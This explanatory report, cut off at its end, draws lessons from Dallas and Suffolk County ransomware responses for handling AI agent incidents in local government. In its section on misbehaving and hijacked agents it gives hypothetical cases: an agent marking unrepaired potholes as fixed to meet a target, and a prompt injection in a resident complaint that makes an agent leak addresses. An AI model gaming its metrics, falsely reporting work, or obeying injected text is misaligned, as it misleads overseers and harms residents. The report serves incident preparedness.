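# Preparing local governments for incidents caused by AI agents: lessons from ransomware reports

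## Ransomware reports and AI agents in local government

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as changing records, sending messages or running commands. Since 2025, cities, counties and councils have begun using agents for tasks like logging repair requests, routing phone calls and sorting applications. An agent with access to a city's systems can damage them, either on its own or under an outsider's control, and local governments have little experience with such emergencies.

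Local governments have plenty of experience with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment, often after stealing copies. After some of the worst attacks, officials wrote after-action reports on what happened, what worked and what should change. These reports are the closest thing local governments have to a record of losing control of their own computers. Attacks continue. Foster City (2026), in California, found ransomware on its networks on 19 March, and malicious software struck Suisun City, also in California, on 7 August, according to the city's *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026).

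### What a local government runs

City governments do many unrelated kinds of work. Joshua Chronley, an official in Kyle, Texas, counted "30 different lines of business" in his, from policing to trash collection to wastewater, according to Route Fifty's *Growing Texas city turns to agentic AI to help with customer service* (2025). Dallas, a far larger city, had more than 40 departments and more than 860 computer applications, according to the after-action report on its own ransomware attack (City of Dallas, 2023). About 200 IT staff looked after those applications, or more than four applications per person. Each department manages its own work, and the city's staff admitted that this brings "a certain lack of organizational cohesion".

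Emergency dispatch is the most urgent of these systems. When someone in the United States dials 911, one program routes the call to a dispatcher, another shows which crews are free, and a third holds the records that officers check on the way. Water billing systems track payments and arrears, which determine whose supply the utility may cut off. Permit systems control who may build, court systems hold warrants and hearing dates, and benefits systems hold the cases of households that depend on public money for food or rent. Some local systems control physical equipment. *Holy Moly* (Ocampo and Bronk, 2021) recounts how a disgruntled software developer attacked the sewage controls of Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000, spilling raw sewage, some of it onto the grounds of a resort hotel.

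Atlanta lost several of these services at once in 2018. Ransomware badly hampered the city's handling of utility payments and sewer requests, police officers wrote their reports by hand, and the municipal court could not hold hearings because staff could not check warrants. Suisun City's attack in August 2026 hit 911 routing, police and fire dispatch, and records. Its dispatchers moved to the Solano County dispatch centre and were still taking calls through it on 22 September, more than six weeks later. The city also postponed water shut-offs twice to give customers who owed money more time to pay. Its permit portal stayed up because it runs outside the city's network.

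Ocampo and Bronk sort such harm by what the victim loses: confidentiality (police evidence leaks), integrity (someone alters the tax database) or availability (the permit website goes down). They point out that lost availability is often the easiest to spot. Ransomware eventually becomes obvious because it makes systems unavailable. An agent that quietly changes records harms integrity instead, and all the computers may keep working while it does so.

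### How a ransomware attack unfolds

An attack usually starts with intruders taking over one account or machine, often through an internet-facing service protected only by a password. In Dallas, a criminal group called Royal connected to a server on 7 April 2023 using the credentials of a service account, which is an account meant for programs rather than people.

From that foothold, the intruders scan the network, work out which machines matter and collect further access. Royal moved around Dallas's systems with legitimate remote-management tools, copied out an estimated 1.169 terabytes of data and planted beacons, small programs that connect back to the attackers for instructions. The city noticed on 3 May, when the encryption began, 26 days after the intruders first got in. This interval between entry and detection is called dwell time. The city didn't notice sooner because, with more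 than 14,000 users on the network, the intruders' activity looked like "a normal process in the IT environment", according to Industry Insider's *Dallas CIO Reveals Details on Ransomware Attack and Response*.

Ransomware attackers encrypt files last, often at night. Royal began encrypting early in the morning and worked through what seemed to be a prioritised list of servers, using Microsoft's own administrative tools. Ocampo and Bronk describe how another strain, RobbinHood, first stops antivirus software, email and anything else that might interfere. It deletes backups and system logs and switches off Windows' automatic repair. It then encrypts each file with a separate key and encrypts those keys with another key. By the time the ransom note appears, the victim has lost the files, the easy ways to recover them and much of the evidence.

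The victim's first job is to stop the harm from spreading (containment), for instance by disconnecting servers or withdrawing an account's access. Restoring services too early can let the harm spread again. Criminals attacked Colorado's transportation department with ransomware in February 2018. The department found and removed the ransomware but checked only the parts of the network where it had appeared. The attackers still had access, the systems failed a second time, and the state declared an emergency and sent a National Guard team.

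Even after a complete recovery, criminals still have the data they stole. St. Paul, Minnesota, refused to pay a ransom in 2025, and the attackers put about 43 gigabytes of its data online, according to the City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026).

### Four weaknesses

Four weaknesses recur in accounts of these attacks, and each of them could matter as much when the cause is an AI agent.

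Detection means noticing harm while it is still happening, and it is usually measured by dwell time. It has failed when the first sign of trouble is the damage itself, such as a ransom note or a resident's complaint. For an agent, detection depends heavily on an action log that records each action in enough detail for someone to reverse it and is kept where the agent cannot alter it.

Authority is being allowed to stop the harm. Its strongest form is stop authority, a named person's recognised power to shut down a system or an agent without asking anyone else. Without it, a technician may see the problem at three in the morning and still be afraid to disconnect a server that the police department regards as its own. In Industry Insider's *What Industry Partners Should Do When the Next Suisun City-Type Attack Hits*, Rob Lloyd, a former city technology chief, describes a remedy in which the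 head of IT or information security acts as the single incident commander and everyone else, including elected officials, supports that person. A formal emergency declaration creates such a command, but Suisun City's council declared its emergency at a meeting that began 29 hours after the infection, so whoever acts in the first hours needs the power beforehand.

Local governments use backups to undo the harm, but RobbinHood ransomware deletes any backups it can reach. They therefore need a separate backup that nobody can change or delete with the credentials used on the live system. Attackers also know that backups matter. St. Paul's first alarm in July 2025 concerned compromised accounts tied to a critical backup server. Backups restore data but cannot recall a message or return a misdirected emergency call to the right desk, and this limit matters more for agents than for ransomware.

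During an incident, cities need to give staff, residents and partners accurate information, even when the usual channels are unreliable and the facts are uncertain. Email may be down, or the attacker may be reading it, so Lloyd advises cities to notify their own departments by other routes. On the day it found the ransomware, Foster City told people that someone might have accessed their information, that it did not yet know whether anyone had, and that they should change their passwords anyway. Two weeks into its own emergency, Suisun City wrote that it had found no sign of harm to personal data and was still looking. Statements like these hold up because they claim only what the city knows, whereas officials run into trouble when they reassure people before the investigation supports it.

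An incident response plan should settle all of this in advance by setting out in writing who does what, and in what order, when systems fail or come under attack. Lloyd says he keeps finding, even in major cities, that the plan is missing or untested. This is one practitioner's view, from a trade article that its editors drafted with the help of generative AI, but he has worked on incidents in several cities.

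### Agents already at work

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives a fuller definition of an agent. It defines an agent as an AI system that takes in information from its surroundings and can "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". An agent consists of at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools. A city has more reason to examine the tools than the model, because an agent's tools and account determine what it can reach. Two agents built on the same model can therefore differ enormously in the damage they could do.

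Kyle, a fast-growing city of 75,000 near Austin, opened a platform for non-emergency "311" requests in March 2025 with an agent from the software company Salesforce. In Washington Technology's *Salesforce launches agentic AI tool for government users* (2025), a city official said the agent launched later, around May. Residents report problems such as potholes or broken streetlights to "Agent Kyle", get an expected completion time and track their request. They can also see a map of problems others have reported. The system had received more than 12,000 requests by August, according to Salesforce.

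The IT director of Kyle, Texas, described the first step, having the agent answer questions from council agendas and similar public documents, as "high value but low risk". That is a fair description of a chatbot, but taking service requests is riskier because they direct the work of crews. In StateTech's *Kyle, Texas, Uses AI to Expedite Citizen Service Delivery* (2025), Assistant City Manager Jesse Elizondo listed streets, utilities, code enforcement and administrative services as departments already using the agent. Route Fifty reported the same month that code enforcement was still to come, along with permitting and possibly the courts. Either way, the city is expanding the agent's use. An agent that closed genuine requests, or opened thousands of false ones, would send crews to the wrong places or fail to send them at all.

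Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls*, reported in July that the parish's emergency communications district was testing an AI agent for surges of 911 calls about a single incident. The agent asks whether the caller is ringing about that incident. Callers who answer yes can get information or updates, and the rest go to a human. The district said that the AI would only direct emergency calls to dispatchers and never handle them. The agent changes no important records, but it controls where a call goes, so it has to recognise when a caller who says yes also needs help, for example because they are trapped in the wreckage. Tyler also warns that speech recognition may fail on strong accents.

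Since 6 March 2026, after a year of onboarding and testing, a "voice AI agent" has answered and routed non-emergency calls to the San Diego County sheriff's communications centre, which receives up to 400,000 of them a year. A spokesperson told Government Technology that the system "doesn't touch 911 at all".

British councils are at an earlier stage. In spring 2026 a group of London boroughs studied agents for council tax, adult social care and requests for information, partly because residents' use of AI was flooding them with applications. LOTI's *Agentic AI in Council Services* (2026), the project's public summary, recommends one shared intake layer that would guide applicants, ask for missing evidence, flag risks and pass a structured file to councils' existing case-management systems. Such an agent could lose or distort an incoming safeguarding referral, but it would not change the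 council tax ledger.

Some AI tools in local government are not agents in this sense. Since May 2026, Barnet, Camden and Dorset have been testing a prototype that sorts householder planning applications and drafts an initial assessment, but a planning officer makes every decision, according to the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. StateScoop reported that Boston's agents analyse the city's open data and return tables and plain-language answers. An error by one of them would probably produce an incorrect table or answer.

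Preparation seems to trail adoption, though there is little data. More than half of US federal agencies plan pilots with agents, and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for switching one off, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026). These figures come from a trade publication's summary and cover only federal agencies, while most cities have far smaller IT departments. State and local bodies do have guidance on adoption, such as the Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*.

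### Misbehaving and hijacked agents

A misbehaving agent takes significant harmful or forbidden actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. For example, a city might tell an agent to reduce the number of overdue repair requests, and the agent might mark several hundred unrepaired potholes as fixed.

A resident's complaint might contain hidden text instructing the agent to email out the addresses of everyone who has complained about a neighbour. If the agent does so, it has been hijacked, meaning that it carries out an attacker's instructions with the access its operator gave it. This technique is called prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator.

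The federal agencies make the same distinction. They define a "control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to set the scope of a task or keep humans in charge. The policies can be explicit or implicit, so the pothole case could qualify even if no one had written down that "fixed" must mean fixed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. A footnote explains that an action resulting from prompt injection therefore counts as instructed, and the agencies would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They define a near-miss as an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

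The agencies wrote their ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which they call "super intelligence" agents. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, and a city could be one of them.

The definition leaves out many problems that a city would still have to deal with. For example, an agent that gives a resident the wrong trash day has made a mistake but has not overridden a control. NIST staff had earlier sketched a broader scheme that would cover some of these errors. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separated attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, from harm through misuse or malfunction, which includes false answers and agents that game their own success metrics. They proposed updating existing cybersecurity practice for attacks and writing new recommendations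 for misuse and malfunction.

Ransomware plans are written for intrusions, so staff revoke credentials, search for other footholds, preserve evidence and call the police. Nearly all of these steps also apply to a hijacked agent. If an agent misbehaves without being hijacked, there is no intruder to remove or prosecute, and the outside party with the answers is probably the vendor. The harm may also fall outside computer security, since the federal agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and the manipulation of physical equipment.

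At first, though, staff are unlikely to know which kind of agent they are facing. In either case, they see an agent's account doing things it should not, and the first step is to cut off its access. The cause matters later, when they decide whether to search for an intruder and whether it is safe to switch the agent back on. Without a log of the agent's actions, including what it read, they may never learn the cause.

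### How far to trust an after-action report

Many after-action reports come from the body under review or from a contractor it pays. The city's own IT department, which was running the network when the Royal ransomware group broke in, wrote the Dallas report. Four of the five headings in its findings are favorable, including "Competent Incident Response Plans" and "Aggressive Incident Response", but the report also recommends improving backup and restoration, reducing outdated technology and revising the response plan. The department has reason to argue both that it performed well and that it needs a bigger budget, so readers should give more weight to its admissions of weakness, and to the times and dates, than to its judgments of its own performance.

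Much of the forensic detail never becomes public. St. Paul officials would not say how the hackers entered, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025). The city published its statutory report almost a year after the attack, and its account begins on the day the city's security systems detected something. Lawyers often advise this kind of caution. Lloyd explains that they review communications first because opposing parties in a lawsuit can obtain unconfirmed statements about the attacker or the ransom. He describes cities that produce two after-action reports, one privileged and one public. One city's report took almost a year because departments and resident boards could not agree on its wording, and technical staff went ahead with their own version in the meantime.

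The Dallas report devotes a section to factors that it says reduced the impact of the 3 May attack, including earlier spending on security. That may be right, but no report can show what would have happened without that spending. Comparing cities helps a little. If the same failure occurs under different attackers in places of different sizes, we can be more confident in that finding than in any one city's explanation of its own outcome. But the published reports are a biased sample, because a city that catches an intruder on the first day may have nothing to publish, and a small town may have no money for an investigation.

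The reports also describe human criminals who want to be paid and therefore eventually announce themselves. Royal's 26 days in Dallas's network ended because the group chose to start encrypting. A misbehaving agent has no ransom to collect and may never do anything so conspicuous, so dwell times from ransomware cases could well understate how long an agent's damage would go unnoticed.

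## Dallas, 2023: nine hours from encryption to disconnected servers

Dallas's security staff identified a possible attack less than an hour after the encryption began, and the city started disconnecting servers eight hours after that. Both times come from the after-action report by the city's IT department, which the city published on 20 September 2023, according to the City of Dallas' *Technology Accountability Report* (2023). The department described its response as quick and aggressive, but the eight-hour gap in its timeline suggests a much slower one.

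### How Royal stayed hidden

After logging in to a server with the service account, the Royal group collected more credentials and listed the city's users, accounts and devices. It copied data out through the same server. Brian Gardner, the city's chief information security officer, told the council that the group took small amounts at a time, according to Industry Insider. It took 1.169 terabytes in total, which was about 815,000 files and roughly 0.03% of the data the city held. That averages about 45 gigabytes a day over 26 days.

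Security software is good at spotting known malicious files and repeated failed logins, but Royal logged in with a valid service account. Service accounts are unusually good cover because they may log in at any hour and no employee uses them who would notice an unfamiliar login. The remote-management tools didn't stand out either, since IT staff use such tools to repair machines from a distance. The combination of account, tools, machines and volume of outgoing data was suspicious. Software can catch such a combination only if it has a record of what each account normally does and somebody investigates the exceptions. An AI agent's account raises the same difficulty, since its harmful actions also come from a valid login and approved tools.

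The City of Dallas report says the city had real-time threat detection, tools that look for abnormal network traffic and an outside firm that helped monitor the logs. In February 2023 the city had also finished a two-week penetration test by the federal agency CISA. The report mentions no alert from the tools or the firm between 7 April and 3 May.

The city also had a warning about Royal. On 2 March, 36 days before the break-in, FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023) described how the group kept its access to victims' networks with ordinary remote-management products such as AnyDesk, LogMeIn and Atera. In one confirmed case, Royal had used a legitimate administrator's account to log on to a domain controller, a server that manages a network's accounts, and then switched off the antivirus software. The agencies advised organisations to audit administrator accounts, grant administrative privileges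 only for limited periods and log all network traffic, including movement between machines.

It's easy to pick out one warning among many in hindsight, and a warning like this doesn't identify which accounts a city should check. But Dallas could have worked out which remote tools its staff needed and blocked the rest, so that any other tool would have stood out. The city did move to eliminate remote-management tools during the emergency, to stop the ransomware from coming back.

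The department nevertheless presents its time to discovery as a success. It counts 27 days, compares this with an average of 204 days for data breaches in general, and credits the city's security program. The comparison is weak because the alert came only after Royal had started encrypting files, while the average includes thefts in which the attackers do nothing to reveal themselves. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security firm's own investigations, reports a global median dwell time of 14 days in 2025. That median is from a different year, so it can't show how Dallas ranked in 2023, but it does suggest that 26 days was not a good result.

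### The morning of 3 May

After the encryption began, monitoring tools alerted the security operations centre to a likely ransomware attack, the City of Dallas told residents that day. The table below gives the main entries from the city's timeline, with the intervals added. The city's times are approximate.

| Time | Event | Since encryption began | Since the attack was identified |
|---|---|---|---|
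| 2:04 | Royal starts encrypting files | 0 h 00 min | – |
| 2:54 | Security team identifies a possible attack and starts analysis | 0 h 50 min | 0 h 00 min |
| 5:00 | Staff begin mitigation procedures | 2 h 56 min | 2 h 06 min |
| 5:23 | Conference call opens | 3 h 19 min | 2 h 29 min |
| 7:46 | Disaster recovery manager learns of the attack | 5 h 42 min | 4 h 52 min |
| 8:05 | City tells its staff about a widespread outage | 6 h 01 min | 5 h 11 min |
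| 8:22 | Chief information officer and chief financial officer learn of the attack | 6 h 18 min | 5 h 28 min |
| 8:30 | City starts its incident response plan and contacts federal authorities | 6 h 26 min | 5 h 36 min |
| 9:05 | Mayor and council learn of the attack | 7 h 01 min | 6 h 11 min |
| 9:35 | City makes emergency dispatch a priority | 7 h 31 min | 6 h 41 min |
| 11:00 | Staff begin disconnecting servers | 8 h 56 min | 8 h 06 min |
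| 11:10 | Ransomware infects critical public safety servers | 9 h 06 min | 8 h 16 min |
| 13:22 | Ransomware infects more servers | 11 h 18 min | 10 h 28 min |
| 17:00 | Staff confirm that servers have been reinfected | 14 h 56 min | 14 h 06 min |
| 5:58, 4 May | Last trace of the ransomware running | 27 h 54 min | 27 h 04 min |

Some steps happened in an odd order. The whole workforce heard about the outage 17 minutes before the chief information officer was officially told. The city's lawyers and emergency managers learned of the attack only at 8:30, when the plan started. Staff began an inventory of infected servers at 9:44, nearly seven hours after the first alert, and the incident team saw the text of the ransom note a minute later. The note was probably already on many machines by then, and investigators eventually found it on 996, according to the City of Dallas' *After Action Review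 Report (AAR) of May 3rd Ransomware Incident* (2023), the presentation that officials gave to the council.

### Two versions of the response

According to the timeline, staff had just begun their analysis at 3 a.m., started mitigation two hours later and did not disconnect any servers until 11 a.m. But the department wrote in the report's executive summary that mitigation "began immediately upon the detection" of the attack, with staff taking high-priority services and the servers supporting them offline. Gardner similarly told the council that by 3 a.m. his teams were on alert and taking systems offline.

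The timeline's specific times deserve more weight than the summary. Its 11:00 entry reads "Begin Disconnecting Servers", and no earlier entry records a shutdown. Elsewhere in the report, the department concedes "an initial delay to identifying and understanding" that an attack was under way. Both versions could still be partly true, because security software can isolate an infected machine by itself, and staff may have switched off a few servers by hand before a larger shutdown at 11:00.

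The city has not explained publicly why disconnection took so long, or who could have ordered it in the middle of the night. One likely reason for the delay is that a shutdown also does damage. Bill Zielinski, the chief information officer, told council members on 8 May that the city had taken some systems down itself to stop the ransomware from spreading, a step he called disruptive but necessary, according to CBS News' *'No ambulance, no sirens'*. A technician who shut systems down at 2:54 would have risked disrupting police dispatch and water payments because of an alert about a *possible* attack.

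Staff may have waited for senior people, since disconnection began only after the chief information officer knew, the plan had started, the mayor had been told and the city had chosen its priorities. Or the team may simply have needed until 11:00 to work out which servers to disconnect. Suffolk County, New York, was also slow to shut down in 2022, when no single person was in charge of its network.

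The damage caused by the delay is hard to estimate. The city counted 173 affected servers at 14:15 and 230 in the end, but published no figures for the hours before disconnection. Royal seems to have worked through a list of priorities, so it may have reached the most valuable servers before anyone could have reacted. But the ransomware was still reaching new servers in the afternoon, so an earlier shutdown would probably have saved some of them.

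The 11:10 entry for the infection of public safety servers, ten minutes after the disconnections began, may record when staff confirmed an infection that had started earlier. A fire department spokesman said the same day that his crews had been on manual dispatch "since early this morning" (Insurance Journal, 2023). An earlier infection would weaken what looks like the best evidence that the delay did harm.

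### A week of dispatch by hand

Dallas kept answering 911 calls throughout but lost the system that turns a call into instructions for a crew. In Government Technology's *Dallas Reports Police, Fire Mistakes After Ransomware Attack*, police and fire union leaders described the manual process that replaced it. Call-takers wrote the details on paper and passed them to dispatchers, who read them out over the radio. Officers then wrote the details down again and looked up the address themselves.

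Jim McDade, the president of the firefighters' association, said the radio was so busy that crews missed messages and calls. Normally, if a caller mentions a gun, the operator types it in and the crew sees it on the way, but after the shutdown crews got little more than an address. Mike Mata of the police association said dispatchers sometimes sent fire crews to the wrong place. He also told CBS News that some officers were stuck at the jail for more than nine hours after the first shutdown because nobody was sure what they could still do on their computers.

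A day after the attack, an off-duty officer requested an ambulance for a man who was not breathing. The officer and a passing shop worker gave CPR while they waited. No ambulance had come after 19 minutes, so a patrol car took the man to the hospital, and he survived.

The city told residents the same day that police and fire service was "unaffected", and on 5 May that key public safety functions "continue as usual". Union leaders have quarrels with city management, and they disagreed with each other on some points. Mata thought officers were in no greater danger, while a women's police association called the outage a serious safety issue. But their accounts are specific and hard to reconcile with the city's reassurances, and a police spokesperson confirmed the 19 minutes.

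City documents give different dates for the end of manual dispatch. The report's restoration checklist marks the dispatch system as restored on 5 May. According to the report's text, the system had regained only basic functions by 8 May, through a manual process, and returned to full automation on 11 May. A later City of Dallas statement called the interruption "brief" and said systems were back online on 6 May. According to the daily updates, the most detailed source, police returned to automatic dispatch on 8 May, and the fire department expected a partial return on 10 May, after technicians had cleaned the equipment in vehicles from 22 stations. Police therefore dispatched manually for about five days and the fire department for at least seven.

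Part of the delay was physical, because the city had to test about 1,900 mobile computers, 1,600 for the police and 300 for the fire department, before it could safely reconnect them. Crews could not give up a vehicle's computer while out on a call.

### Recovery, interrupted

Staff began rebuilding the dispatch servers at noon on 3 May, while the ransomware was still running. New infections followed at 13:22, and at 17:00 staff confirmed that servers were being reinfected. The department then paused restoration because its security software had not fully neutralised the malware, which could still spread through the network. Before they resumed rebuilding, staff worked to remove the malware, blocked remote-management tools, tightened security settings and checked that these measures worked. Unlike Colorado's transportation department in 2018, Dallas caught the problem within hours.

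After that, teams worked around the clock to wipe machines, reinstall software and restore servers from backups. Dallas still had its backups, unlike Nevada, where attackers deleted them in 2025. The city rebuilt 230 servers and 1,168 workstations, about a tenth of its 14,000 devices. It retired more than 100 of the affected servers because they held outdated or inessential software.

Other services came back slowly. The municipal court closed on 3 May and reopened on 30 May, with trials and jury duty still suspended. The water utility stopped disconnecting customers because many could not pay their bills. Libraries asked borrowers to keep their books because staff could not check them in, and on 13 June the library system was still being rebuilt.

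The department says it restored more than 90% of its systems within 18 days, which would be by 21 May. In the council presentation, it dated the same milestone to 9 June, 37 days after the attack. The later date fits its own checklist better, because only about a third of the nearly 70 entries had returned to normal use by 21 May. The entries differ in size, so that third could cover more than a third of the machines, but it is unlikely to cover 90%.

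### Stolen data and costs

Through most of May, the city told residents that it had no indication of a data leak, even on 19 May, when Royal appeared to threaten to publish city data. Its investigators first identified sensitive information in the stolen files on 14 June, according to the City of Dallas' *Update on Ransomware Incident & Personal Data Protection*. The files included Social Security numbers and medical details. In August the city reported that the attack had potentially exposed the information of 30,253 people, 26,212 of them in Texas. It sent those affected letters offering two years of identity protection and expected to send a second round late in the year.

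The update says the intruders downloaded data until 4 May, but the after-action report places the thefts before 3 May. If the update is right, Royal may still have been copying files after the city noticed the attack.

The council budgeted $8.5 million for the response. On 9 August it approved almost $8.6 million in payments to vendors for hardware, software, consultants and monitoring, according to Urgent Communications' *Dallas to pay vendors $8.6M for their ransomware recovery services*. That is less than the more than $9.5 million that Atlanta spent or the $19 million that Baltimore reportedly spent, according to The Record's *Dallas*. City employees also worked 39,590 hours on the response by the end of July, equal to about 19 people working full time for a year. The IT department documented 14,158 of those hours, so other departments seem to have worked most of them.

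Royal later renamed itself BlackSuit. The FBI and CISA reported that by August 2024 the group had demanded more than $500 million from its victims and was still using legitimate remote-management software to stay in their networks. In July 2025 an international police operation took down four of the group's servers and nine of its domains, according to the Justice Department.

### Does the report's praise hold up?

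Some of the evidence supports the city's favourable assessment of its response. The phones kept working, staff had practised the paper procedures beforehand, and the last trace of the ransomware came 27 hours after the first alert. The department compares that with an average of 73 days to contain a breach. The timing supports the claim, although the ransomware may have run its course rather than been stopped by the city. The Record asked outside experts to judge the city's assessment. Darren Guccione, who runs a security company, said parts of the response followed best practice. Nick Hyatt of the security firm Optiv said an ideal response would catch the attackers before they struck, but victims often find out too late.

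The praise for the city's planning is harder to accept. The department credits its tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined emergency, with prompt attention to the attack, but it started the response plan more than five and a half hours after identifying a possible attack. The council presentation lists "Incident Response Plan Revisions" among its findings, while the published report instead lists "Competent Incident Response Plans".

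The recommendations also undercut the report's account of the city's defences. An earlier section describes a comprehensive backup system with offline storage and regular tests. In the recommendations, the department admits that the city puts applications into use without backup and recovery procedures designed for them, that staff do not secure servers consistently, and that several significant applications run on software its makers no longer support. These gaps remained even though security spending had risen from $3.4 million in 2019 to $7.8 million in 2023, and the security staff had grown from 18 people in 2020 to 35.

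More surprisingly, none of the seven published recommendations deals specifically with service accounts, which is how Royal got in. None sets a target for how quickly staff should disconnect servers or names anyone who may order it at night. The closest is a general instruction to keep reviewing the response plan. The city may have dealt with both problems in private, since it withheld some findings because of the federal criminal investigation and offered the council a closed session on security. It also said it was resetting every user account and adding new controls. But another city that followed only the published recommendations could still take eight hours to disconnect its servers.

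## Suffolk County, 2022: a network with no single person in charge

Suffolk County, on Long Island in New York, had several IT teams that answered to different elected officials, whereas Dallas had one IT department for the whole city. Intruders were inside the county's computers for almost nine months before ransomware struck on 8 September 2022. That day, one office warned the central IT department and disconnected itself, but most of the county's network stayed connected for more than four hours afterward.

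Nobody could order a shutdown across all departments, and the earlier warnings did not reach anyone able and willing to act on them. These are separate problems, because a person with the power to order a shutdown can do little if the warnings never reach them.

### Who controlled the computers

County Executive Steve Bellone controlled the main Department of Information Technology, which Commissioner Scott Mastellon ran. The county clerk, the sheriff and other separately elected officials had their own networks, according to the Long Island newspaper Newsday. The clerk, Judy Pascale, handled deeds and mortgages, and her IT director, Peter Schlussler, worked for her, not for Mastellon. Party politics added to the division, since Bellone was a Democrat and Republicans ran three of the separate networks.

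The networks were still connected, and the centre had a say over equipment. Pascale wanted a new firewall, the device that filters traffic between a network and the internet, because the manufacturer had stopped supporting her existing one in 2019. In June 2022 Mastellon wrote that her office had "not demonstrated an appropriate justification", according to emails that Newsday reviewed, and his steering committee voted against the purchase. A legislative committee had already postponed her funding request three times. Her office agreed to a cheaper virtual firewall but did not have it in place when the attack came. Pascale was responsible for her network, but Mastellon, who did not run it, could refuse her equipment.

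The worst weakness was in the connection between the county's network and the clerk's. IT staff had created a "pass-through" in the county's outer firewall, so only the clerk's outdated firewall inspected internet traffic bound for that office. A special committee of the county legislature that investigated the attack could not establish whether the clerk's office had asked for the pass-through, but it found that only the IT department could have created it, according to Messenger Papers' *County Legislature Issues Final Report on Cyber Attack*.

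No single person was in charge of security across Suffolk County's network. The county had no chief information security officer, who would normally set security policy for every department, although its own risk report had recommended hiring one. It also had no plan for responding to a cyberattack. A 2018 law required the IT department to report on cyber risks every year, but it filed only one report before the attack, according to Newsday's *Suffolk cybersecurity coordination, compliance set for changes*. The top security post was coordinator, held by Brian Bartholomew, who had retired from the county in 2021 and stayed in the role as a consultant.

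### Nine months of warnings

In December 2021 intruders entered the clerk's network through a flaw in Log4j, a free and widely used piece of logging software. County staff, with the clerk's office taking part, searched for vulnerable copies that month but missed some. Bellone later said the intruders spent eight months there creating fake accounts and installing Bitcoin-mining software, according to Fox 5 NY's *Major cybersecurity flaws led to Suffolk County ransomware attack*. They may not all have been the same people. Long Island Press (2023) quoted an investigation that found several actors at different times and could not tell when BlackCat, the ransomware group, first got in. BlackCat was therefore inside for at most nine months, and possibly less.

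The first serious warning went to Mastellon. On 24 February 2022 the security firm CyberDefenses, which Bellone's administration had hired, rated nearly every part of the county's network at the highest possible risk. Mastellon could change the main network and press his superiors for money or new rules, which gave him more power to act than anyone else below the county executive. Newsday reported that the legislative committee found he had told only one of his superiors about the assessment, a deputy county executive whom he could not name. Days after receiving it, he assured lawmakers that the county had "significant safeguards in place". He later testified that his department had been working on each of the problems.

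On 21 June a court officer who had been in contact with an FBI agent told the district attorney's office of the FBI's suspicions, and the office emailed Bartholomew about a "possible ransomware event", according to Newsday. The district attorney had no access to the county's systems and could only pass on the tip. An FBI agent also spoke to Bartholomew directly about suspicious traffic that might involve the clerk's network. Bartholomew checked with other staff and answered that "none of my equipment is lighting up", and Schlussler reported "nothing on our side". Bartholomew could look for intruders and ask questions, but he was a contractor, and the suspect network belonged to the clerk, an elected official. The warning went no further than the IT department's security team, according to a summary of the committee's report on the security blog Breached.company, which is a weaker source than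 the report itself.

The tip was correct. Forensic investigators later found that intruders had accessed the clerk's servers in June, although no ransomware had run yet, according to Newsday's *Suffolk cyber incursion began a week before full-scale attack, report says*. A thorough search of those servers might have exposed the intruders eleven weeks before the encryption.

The attackers found a folder of passwords on the clerk's network and, around 21 August, moved into the main county network. That month the county's security software, Cortex, flagged attempts to steal account names and passwords. When the IT department's security team emailed Schlussler about one alert, he asked for background and said he had "no insight to what this is about". He had the power to disconnect the clerk's network but lacked the information to judge whether he should. The IT department, by contrast, received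 so many Cortex alerts that staff at times diverted them to spam folders.

On 2 September a technician in the clerk's office asked Bartholomew for records of traffic arriving from the main network. Bartholomew wrote that access needed approvals and might "create tension in the county". Five days later he agreed to a meeting and offered some of the data, but he refused direct access because he could not limit the clerk's staff to their own traffic. "Take that up with management," he said. His worry about privacy was reasonable in a county where the district attorney wanted a server that no other department could open. But the people who suspected a problem could not see the evidence, and asking management for access would delay them.

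At 2:14 p.m. on 7 September, the clerk's office told Bartholomew that it had received its third Cortex alert of the day, that the last two indicated malicious activity, and that they needed to act as soon as possible. The clerk's office also alerted the district attorney's office, which referred the matter back to Bartholomew. The intruders began encrypting files within hours.

### The shutdown on 8 September

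At 3 a.m., the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps local governments monitor their networks, emailed Schlussler about the attack. Long Island Press, which saw the center's report, wrote that he did not tell IT leaders outside his office until after 11. But emails that Newsday obtained show that at 8:28 the clerk's office told ten technology staff and officials, including Mastellon's deputy, that malware was spreading on its systems and asked for tools to remove it. None of them seems to have treated the message as a reason to shut anything down.

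At 10:53 the clerk's office sent the IT department a copy of the ransom note. By 11:18, 25 minutes later, the office had shut off its backups and all outside access, and it emailed Mastellon about a "radical malware attack". Staff took the rest of the county, with nearly 600 servers, offline after 4 p.m. by physically unplugging network connections, more than four and a half hours after that email.

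The county said it had acted immediately and finished within four hours. It explained that its network was larger and run by "multiple departments", all of which it had to coordinate with. That is a fair description of a network with no single person in charge. The IT department controlled the outer firewall and could probably have cut everyone's internet connection sooner, but it would have had to take down the sheriff's and comptroller's systems on its own judgment.

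The lost hours may have mattered less than they seem to. John Kennedy, the county comptroller and a political rival of Bellone, argued that the early shutdown saved the clerk's backups, and the clerk's office did resume work on site within weeks. Michael Nizich, a computer scientist at the New York Institute of Technology, thought the thieves had taken most of the data well before that morning, because downloading four terabytes would have taken much more than six hours.

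Full control of a network does not guarantee speed, either. Schlussler's office disconnected more than eight hours after the 3 a.m. email, about as long as Dallas took after its first alert, perhaps because the email sat unread. Someone on duty at night who could read alerts and act on them would have helped Suffolk more than a faster shutdown at noon, and a proper search in June would have helped even more. The committee drew a more limited conclusion, that the county might have averted the attack if staff had acted on the alerts of late August and early September.

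### The price of the attack and of emergency powers
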